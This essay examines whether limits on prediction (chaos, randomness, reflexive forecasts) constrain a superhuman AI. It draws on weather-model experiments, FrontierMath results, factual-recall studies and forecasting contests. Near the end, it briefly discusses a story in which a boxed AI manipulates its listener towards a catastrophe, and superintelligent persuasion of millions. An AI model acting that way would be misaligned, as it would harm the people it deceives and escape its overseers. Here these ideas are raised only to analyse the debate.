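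Adjusting the starting conditions reduced the average squared error of the forecasts at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 cases, where the starting conditions were fitted to 32 days of later weather, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

The method used information that no forecaster has in advance. Chaos makes such information very useful because it magnifies small differences in starting conditions until they are easy to see. Someone who sees roughly where a pinball is after 12 bounces, and knows the table exactly, can work out where it started far more precisely than any camera could have measured at the time. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting conditions in real time remains an open question. When they added the average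 of all their adjustments to the usual starting conditions, the error over 30 days fell by only 1 to 2%.

They nevertheless argue that the atmosphere must be more predictable than meteorologists thought, because good month-long forecasts could not exist if small errors always ruined large-scale predictions within two weeks. But the adjustments may be correcting GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its squared error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted values, so 21% may understate how much the adjustments improved the description of the atmosphere.

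In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found that adjusting GraphCast's parameters instead of its starting conditions reduced the error by a similar amount, as did many mixtures of the two. Errors in the starting conditions and errors in the model can therefore explain the same observations equally well. They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that a second model can help separate the two kinds of error.

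A good fit also leaves open whether the starting conditions already determined the later weather. If somebody nudges the pinball slightly at its third bounce, a ball with a slightly different starting position and no nudge could follow nearly the same path from then on. Adjusted starting conditions might likewise imitate the effect of small disturbances that reached the large weather systems days later. The experiment therefore shows that some starting conditions produce good month-long forecasts in GraphCast, but not that better measurements would find them.

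### Averages beyond the horizon

Even if nobody can predict whether it will rain in a city on 10 March next year, local records may show that it rains there on 30% of March days. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain still has 0.881 bits of uncertainty about that day, but can expect rain on about 300 of every 1,000 March days.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that forecasters can often predict such statistics for fairly simple chaotic systems, even when they cannot predict particular events. A more intelligent forecaster might do this better than people can, or find regularities that people have missed.

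Chaos can also make the averages unpredictable, because tiny differences at the start may determine which of several patterns a system settles into. Suppose a region's climate could settle into a wet pattern, with rain on half of all days, or a dry one, with rain on a tenth. A forecaster who thinks the two patterns equally likely should give a 30% chance of rain, but the long-run share of wet days will be either 50% or 10%. As with the coin from the drawer, observing the region for a while will show which it is.

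Observation helps much less if the frequencies themselves keep changing chaotically, because records soon go out of date. Heninger and Johnson add that some regularities can persist even then, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls.

People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, with errors typically growing substantially in less than a second. It infers that if a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second. However, it acknowledges that much human behaviour is predictable, and that researchers usually cannot distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of the whole brain. A person's choice may depend on the average activity of many neurons, which could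 be steady even if each neuron's activity is not.

### Opponents who randomise

An opponent can also be unpredictable on purpose. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The guesser wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ.

Suppose the hider lets a fair coin decide. If the guesser chooses heads with probability q, the guesser's chance of winning is:

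q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

The answer is one half for every value of q, so no strategy can do better on average, however intelligent the guesser is. The guesser can gain an advantage only by getting information about the coin before choosing. A computer program that expands a short secret number into a long list of choices gives weaker protection than a coin or a device based on radioactive decay. With enough computing power, the guesser could work out the secret number from the early choices, as an eavesdropper could with a cipher that has a short key.

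The drawback of this protection is that a hider who always follows a fair coin wins only half the time, even against a foolish opponent. Randomising is also useless when one option is better. For example, a chess player who tossed a coin to choose between a good move and a bad one would lose more often.

People who try to choose randomly without a device usually switch between the options too often. Suppose a hider switches between heads and tails 60% of the time. Both still come up equally often, so counting them doesn't help the guesser, but a guesser who always predicts a switch will win 60% of the rounds.

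In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that used such habits to play against people. It tracked what a player tended to do after each recent pattern of wins, losses and switches, and won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. A machine that guessed at random would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. Even so, predicting choices with 53.3% accuracy removes only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty per choice. A better predictor might remove more, but the machine's results do not show how much more could be removed.

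Claude Shannon built a simpler machine that beat his colleague Hagelbarger's machine when the machines played each other. A player that follows a rule to exploit its opponents' habits can become predictable too.

Practice and high stakes seem to help people randomise. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players still switched the direction of their serves too often, though they came closer to ideal play than people in laboratory experiments. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta reported that neither kickers nor goalkeepers showed any such pattern in 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football.

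### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Someone who hears a forecast may respond in a way that makes it wrong. Suppose that, without a published forecast, a motorway has a 90% chance of a traffic jam on any given Friday. When a radio station announces a chance p, some drivers stay away, and the true chance becomes 0.9 − 0.8p. If the station announces 90%, the true chance falls to 18%.

The station can still give an accurate forecast if it allows for the drivers' response. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p gives a forecast of 50%. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast exists whenever people's response changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Simon used Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which also guarantees that suitable prices exist in logical induction.

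To find that value, the station has to know how drivers respond to its forecasts. Records from before the forecasts began would show jams on 90% of Fridays but contain no information about that response, however many years they covered. The station needs a new source of data, so it has to publish different forecasts and observe the results.

It could also announce, each time, the chance that its last forecast produced. Starting from 90%, its forecasts would be 18%, then 76%, 30% and 66%, approaching 50% because each miss is 80% as large as the one before. If drivers responded so strongly that each extra percentage point in the forecast lowered the true chance by more than one point, the misses would grow instead.

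If people respond abruptly to a forecast, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. If a man always does the opposite of what he hears forecast, such as whether he will go out tonight, he makes every announced forecast wrong, like the program Turing used to show that the halting problem is unsolvable. His behaviour is still predictable, since a forecaster who knows him well could write down a correct prediction and not show it to him.

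A forecast can also make itself true. If a trusted analyst says a sound bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the analyst says the bank is safe, depositors leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so the analyst cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, and the choice helps determine whether the bank fails.

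In financial markets, traders respond to forecasts by buying and selling. If they notice that a share always rises in January, they will buy it in December, which moves the rise earlier and eventually removes the pattern. AI Impacts therefore suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to disappear once people learn to exploit it. A trader who finds a pattern first can profit from it, but each purchase pushes up the price and leaves less to gain from the next one.

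## Measured gains from better or longer thinking

To measure what thinking adds, researchers have to hold the information fixed and vary only the thinking. If a trader spots a pattern before her rivals, her profits don't show whether she thought harder about the same prices or had better information. Separating the two is easiest in mathematics, where the wording of a problem and the rules of logic usually determine the answer. It is hardest for predictions about people's lives, because nobody knows how accurate a prediction from the available data could be.

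### Mathematics

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, some of which would take a specialist several days to solve. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 unpublished problems. The model solved six in a web app, where it could search the internet, and six in Epoch's usual test setup. Together the runs solved eight different problems, so a second attempt added two solutions even though the model had learned nothing in between.

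A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 38% of the 48 problems. OpenAI had paid for the test and had the problems and solutions for 28 of them, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

In May 2026 a review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Even a perfect reasoner would have lost marks wherever the official answer was wrong, so its score would have levelled off below 100%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the repairs to Tier 4, which corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

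On the unrepaired set, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. Some of GPT-5 Pro's failures therefore came from the model rather than the problems, since a later model found the answers. The gain can't be attributed to better thinking alone, because the newer model may also know more mathematics.

A model can also pass a test with known answers by finding a solution instead of deriving it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about. This search was useful but did not measure the model's reasoning.

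Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set up a stricter test. Bloom chose 68 Erdős conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. All were still open in August 2026, so AI models could not have memorised the solutions. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check line by line.

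OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other recent models, including its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which raised the total to five. The table combines all its attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
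| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Erdős Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that, for any fraction, the largest number can be below that fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. The answer follows from definitions that Erdős had, so the 95 years of uncertainty about it were purely logical.

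This comes closest to measuring the effect of longer thinking with the information held fixed, since the same model worked on the same problems. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each. The extra attempts varied in budget and setup, so they don't show how success grows with spending.

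Even in the official run, Astra could spend nearly twice the intended amount, because its prices were not yet public and the software calculated costs at an older model's rates. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405.

The models also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It probably made little difference, because such a library did not raise the success rate in an earlier test on other open conjectures. Having to write proofs in Lean may have mattered more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean, mainly because it relied on a theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal version.

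By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. Astra's failures in the summer were therefore poor evidence that those problems were out of reach. However, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such claims, that "successes are announced and failures are not", so a success rate can't be calculated from the published successes.

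Another project, First Proof, avoided leaked answers by using ten problems whose authors had kept their proofs private. Expert referees graded the written proofs of four AI systems, so the proofs did not have to be in Lean. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's proof passed.

### Remembering facts

A mathematician in a locked room could in principle settle problem 1, but could not work out who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. That question comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for language models. A model without internet access can answer only if training has left some trace of the fact in its parameters.

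In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models three sets of factual questions, with no search, and varied how much reasoning each model wrote before answering. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure.

For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise the share of right answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much with almost no gain in accuracy. False answers often became more common, rising on SimpleQA by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers, 95% were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one wrong answer, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented details along the way.

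Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with the data-processing inequality, which implies that a model's reply cannot contain more information about the answer than the trained model does, however long it thinks. They also use Fano's inequality to derive a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers and the model contains I bits of information about the right one, it can be right at most (I + 1)/log₂ m of the time. For a birthday with 365 possible dates, a model that contains 4 bits can be right at most 59% of the time. The limit is loose, since it is 12% for a model with no information about the birthday, while a blind guess would be right only 0.3% of the time.

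The theorem doesn't establish how much information a model contains, so it alone cannot show that more thinking is useless. Zhao and colleagues also compared models with thinking on and off (for the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimum setting). The table gives percentages of SimpleQA questions. Apart from rounding, the remainder are questions the models declined to answer.

| Model | Right, thinking off | Right, thinking on | False, thinking off | False, thinking on |
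|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |

GPT-5 doubled its score after thinking for fewer than 500 tokens on average, so a little thinking can help a great deal, though thinking much longer adds almost nothing. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, got no more answers right, perhaps because it had stored few of the facts, but it declined to answer far more often.

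Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether thinking lets a model retrieve facts it has stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue without thinking. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, it might have to say where Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at that club.

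GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, the strongest models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, but with thinking they missed only 11 to 12%. Among models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. Some of the recovered facts were lucky inferences, and the storage test may have missed some stored facts. Even so, the difference between stored and unstored facts is what we would expect from the data-processing inequality. Thinking increases the information a model can use without increasing the total, like the extra column that helped a simple predictor with the staircase light.

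Thinking helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, but could directly recall only 63% of those it had stored. Thinking raised that recall rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for facts from popular pages.

Reasoning can help a model answer factual questions even when there are no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, this filler raised the share of right answers from 20.6% to 26.2%, while real reasoning gave about 28%. Writing more text gives the model more rounds of computation before it answers. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

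The content of the reasoning matters too. Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Recalling related facts can also mislead the model. Reasoning that contained only correct facts led to a right answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% when at least one fact was false. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce more false facts, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

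By one estimate, choosing only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Checking the facts required a web search, so that gain doesn't come from thinking alone.

Models may also not yet reason about facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to factual questions raised gpt-oss-20b's scores by just over one point. The same prompt did not raise its mathematics scores, because training had already taught it to reason well there. Better training might therefore help models recall more stored facts from the same parameters.

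More computation can help a model answer obscure questions when it can also search for information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions that require piecing together obscure information. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

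### Forecasting

A forecaster who follows the news has some, but never all, of the relevant information, so she could improve by learning more or by making better use of what she knows. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran four tournaments from 2011 to 2015 on questions about world politics. They involved over 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts (Satopää, 2023, *Bias, Information, Noise*). One participating research group, the Good Judgment Project, found three ways to get better forecasts: training people in probability, putting them in teams, and picking out those with the best records, known as superforecasters.

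*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to divide improvements in forecasting into changes in bias, noise and information. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as the effect of a forecaster's mood. Information is how closely the forecasts follow what happens.

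Their model is more elaborate, but a simple version shows how the parts add up. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If q is the best probability that the forecaster's information supports, then on average:

Brier score = average of q(1 − q) + bias² + variance of the noise

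Suppose a forecaster's information supports 80% on half the questions and 20% on the others. Her answers are 5 percentage points too high on average, and they also vary randomly by 15 points up or down. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 from the uncertainty her information leaves, plus 0.0025 from bias and 0.0225 from noise, for a total of 0.185. If nine such forecasters have independent noise, their average forecast has a ninth of the noise variance and scores 0.165. Perfect use of the same information would score 0.16, and only new information could lower that.

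*Bias, Information, Noise* found that all three of the project's methods worked partly by reducing noise. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, two of the researchers said noise was a much bigger factor than they had expected. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) applied the same model to ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of information.

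People can reduce noise and bias without learning new facts, so these results suggest that people fail to use much of what they know. But a superforecaster may score well on the information part either because she reads more or because she infers more from the same articles. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give every forecaster the same articles and no others.

In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a forecasting system that searched for news articles and then reasoned about them with a version of GPT-4. The full system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd on forecasting websites (lower is better). Without its training in forecasting, the system scored 0.186, and when they also removed the news articles, it scored 0.206. Search therefore improved the score by about 0.020 and the training by about 0.007. Current models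 reason far better than GPT-4 and might get more out of the same articles.

Answers can leak into tests on past events, because a model may have trained on later news, or a search may return an article written after the event. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best language model had 0.101. A calibrated forecaster would get roughly the first score by giving the likelier outcome of every question a 91% chance, and roughly the second by giving it 89%. The best model, GPT-4.5, doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, but it outscored several models on the leaderboard that do.

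The institute estimated that if the trend continued, language models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The scores predate every model released in 2026, so the gap may already have closed.

The forecasting website Metaculus ran contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. The professionals won all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and their lead did not shrink over that year. The AI systems could search the news, so lack of access to information was probably not the only reason they lost.

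Neither contest isolates the effect of reasoning, because the people and the AI systems chose their own sources. A clean comparison would give each model the same articles and vary how long it thinks. Averaging several answers from one model would also show how much of its error is noise. Zhao and colleagues similarly took the majority answer from 15 attempts at factual questions. This reduced GPT-5 mini's false answers by 8 points but added almost no right ones.

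### Children's lives

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues set up a contest to find out how well anyone could predict what happens to families. They used an American study that had followed several thousand children since birth, most of them born to unmarried parents. Contestants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected up to about the child's ninth birthday. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

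The contest, called the Fragile Families Challenge, drew 160 teams, many of which used complex machine-learning methods. The organisers scored them by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and guessing the average for everyone gives an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

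The teams' predictions also resembled one another more than they resembled the truth. Nearly all of the teams failed to predict which children would do unexpectedly well or badly. This agreement is weak evidence that they had reached the limit of what could be predicted from the data, as it was for the networks that all gave 50% at Young's place B. All 160 teams trained on the same 2,121 families, and most used similar methods.

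### Missing variables or poor learning

In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, set out to explain the weak predictions. They divided the average squared error of a prediction f(X) into two parts:

total error = irreducible error + learning error

The irreducible error is the variance in the outcome among families with the same values of X. The learning error is the average squared gap between f(X) and the true average outcome for those families. A better method or more training data can reduce only the learning error, but new variables can reduce the irreducible error, as the gene test did for the patients.

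No two families match on all 12,942 variables, so we can't measure the irreducible error directly by seeing how much outcomes differ between families with identical answers.

Researchers can instead train the same method on larger and larger samples. Suppose its error, as a share of the error from guessing the average, is 0.90 with 500 families, 0.85 with 1,000 and 0.825 with 2,000. Each doubling of the sample reduces the error by half as much as the one before, so the error is heading toward 0.80. Adding more families would then improve that method very little.

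The plateau at 0.80 could still be a limit of the method, like the simple predictor's failure with the staircase light. If another method gets below 0.80 with the same variables, and the result holds on new families, then some of the remaining error was learning error. If no method does, the question stays open, because failing to reduce the error doesn't show that it is irreducible.

A simple model may have nearly matched the best teams because the other variables contained little useful information, or because 2,121 families were too few to learn how to use them.

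Lundberg and colleagues therefore interviewed 40 of the families in depth to look for causes that the data had left out. They concluded that several kinds of missing information contribute to irreducible error. Some events happen after the data collection ends, such as the death of a parent when the child is 12. The survey also left out questions it could have included, and measured some things only crudely. The researchers expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

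The interviews are good evidence that important variables were missing, but forty families are too few to show how much of the error came from the missing variables. An interviewer who hears about a child's life afterwards can also usually find an event that seems to explain the grades, including events that had no such effect in other families. To check, researchers would have to measure the suspected causes in a new group of children and see whether predictions improved.

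Larger datasets have brought better predictions for some outcomes. The neural network life2vec, published in 2023 by Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues, treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It used Danish registers of the jobs, incomes, addresses and medical diagnoses of about six million people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and by the researchers' main measure it was about 11% better than the best alternative method. The alternatives used the same registers, so at least some of their error was learning error, as it was for the weather models that neural networks have since outperformed.

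But life2vec doesn't show whether the ceiling on accuracy in the Fragile Families Challenge could be raised. It was trained on over a thousand times as many people, used different variables and predicted a different outcome, and medical records obviously help predict who will die. A test of the ceiling would keep the outcome the same and change one thing at a time, first adding more children while keeping the same questions, then adding more questions about the same children.

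## Whether the limits on prediction limit a superhuman AI

The 160 teams that tried to predict children's lives hardly beat a model with four variables, and weather forecasts aren't useful more than a few weeks ahead. If most of what matters in the world is this hard to predict, an AI far more intelligent than any person might gain little from its intelligence. Two arguments support this conclusion, and one needs much stronger premises than the other.

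The modest argument runs:

1. Some uncertainty remains however long an agent thinks about the data it has.
2. Some important decisions turn on that uncertainty.
3. Agents have to make some of those decisions before anything resolves it.

So even an ideal reasoner will sometimes act and be wrong. The one-time pad, the opponent who tosses a fair coin and the decaying nucleus all support the first premise, and everyday life has many examples of the other two.

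The strong argument adds:

4. Decisions of this kind make up most of the ones that bring wealth or power.
5. People already make them nearly as well as anyone could.

The conclusion is that superhuman intelligence gains little over human intelligence, but this doesn't follow without the last premise, which people who make the argument sometimes leave out. Suppose nobody could predict the daily direction of some market more than 60% of the time, and the best traders manage 52%. Almost all the uncertainty remains in both cases, 0.971 bits a day at 60% accuracy and 0.999 at 52%. But over 10,000 one-dollar bets at even odds, a trader who is right 52% of the time wins about $400, and one who reached the limit would win about $2,000.

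### Whether the important decisions are the unpredictable ones

Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence might have little room to outdo people at a task if people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or if it is so hard that not even a superintelligence could do it well. They looked for hard tasks in forecasting because a superintelligence would seem to have an unusually large advantage there, and found them in predicting chaotic systems such as the weather.

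AI Impacts applies this to a kind of story about very powerful AI, in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. Such a plan would depend at some point on a chaotic system, so no intelligence could foresee the result. This is a good objection to the story, but AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries depend on such stories. Heninger and Johnson also say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to exceed human ability, so their work supports the modest argument but not the strong one.

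The computer scientists Barak and Edelman come closer to the strong argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They claim that the further ahead one looks, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a rule of thumb, until the improvement disappears. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but a company can't confidently evaluate a ten-year strategy without trying it. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short-term work. They expect a firm run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

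As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had sorted by later occupation.

| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
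| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. AI Impacts replies that leaders could score lower than this if they also need charisma, since few people have both. Barak and Edelman also think that decisions involving more people are harder to predict, so intelligence should matter less in large companies, but the average score of chief executives rises with company size.

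Better forecasters can also predict further ahead. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reports that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. Those events were still within about a year, but Barak and Edelman are thinking of strategies that take a decade or more. For longer periods, Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

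Sotala also cites a long-running study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Among participants in the top 1% for ability, 7.5% of the highest quarter had earned patents, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter. Extra intelligence therefore seems to help even among very intelligent people. But this finding is compatible with Barak and Edelman's view, because others can judge a patentable invention on its merits, which makes it the kind of product they call short-term.

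AI Impacts, which published Heninger and Johnson's work on chaos, thinks Barak and Edelman overreach. It considers it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligent AI, because people do many predictable things badly and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems, where finding the best rule of thumb can itself be difficult. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that the advantage may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero. Barak and Edelman claim only that their conclusions are more likely to be true than false.

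### How close people are to the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the premise that people are already near the limit, at least for some tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe that the irreducible error in both areas is high and that people are "essentially near that limit".

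The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects much faster progress, quotes these predictions and accepts that some error is irreducible, but argues that there is no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, someone looking for the best possible forecasters would have picked professional pundits, but superforecasters later did better. Evolution didn't select people for scoring well in forecasting contests, so it would be a coincidence if it had produced the best possible forecasters.

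Past improvements show that earlier champions had not reached the limit, but not how far away it is now, since records can keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts as they approach it. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, expects evidence to refute the predictions about both forecasting and persuasion. To refute the one about forecasting, AI systems would have to clearly beat the best human teams. In contests up to late 2025, they were approaching superforecasters but still behind.

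Being unpredictable gives people only limited protection from persuasion. Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people if it could not predict their responses. Unpredictability would make it hard to control one particular person for long, but a persuader who writes to a million people doesn't need to know how each will react. If a better message persuades 3% of them instead of 2%, it persuades 10,000 more people, even if nobody could have predicted which people they would be.

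Critics of the strong argument also say that it would have ruled out human achievement. If greater intelligence were of little use in an unpredictable world, people should have little advantage over chimpanzees. Yet people eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon, even though weather, wars and epidemics were no easier for our ancestors to predict.

Barak and Edelman respond that human progress came mainly from language, printing and science, which let people with the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors build on each other's work. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was more intelligent. Their argument weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but it doesn't show that human progress is nearly over. An AI that could read everything people have written and share its own discoveries among many copies could also build on earlier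 work.

Defenders of the premise would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, and nobody has shown this. Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology turned it into a skilled profession. The atmosphere remained just as chaotic, but forecasters had learned which measurements to use. Nobody has shown that other fields have as much left to discover as weather forecasting did, so the room for improvement has to be measured field by field.

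### Steering instead of predicting

An agent can often get what it wants from a system by acting on it instead of predicting it, but the strong argument also assumes that prediction is necessary.

On the pinball table, a forecaster who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. A player who could measure its position that precisely after every bounce, and nudge the ball back towards its intended path, would keep the error to at most half a millimetre, even after a million bounces. Both need the same amount of information per bounce, but the player can collect it during the game, while the forecaster must have it all before the ball moves.

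Real players can't nudge the ball mid-course like this, but experts catch it on a flipper and aim for ramps that bring it back to them. AI Impacts notes that an AI could outplay people by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. A player who does this doesn't need to know where the ball would be after 12 bounces.

Some plans work without any measurement. A rigid pendulum balanced upright falls over at the slightest disturbance, and nobody can predict which way. But if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright.

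Thinking can also produce plans that succeed whatever happens. Suppose a farmer believes that a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. One crop earns $100,000 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, and another does the reverse, so each earns $50,000 on average. A breeder then develops a variety that earns $80,000 in any weather. The farmer's average income rises by $30,000, although her forecast is no better. A perfect forecast would now add only $20,000, compared with $50,000 before.

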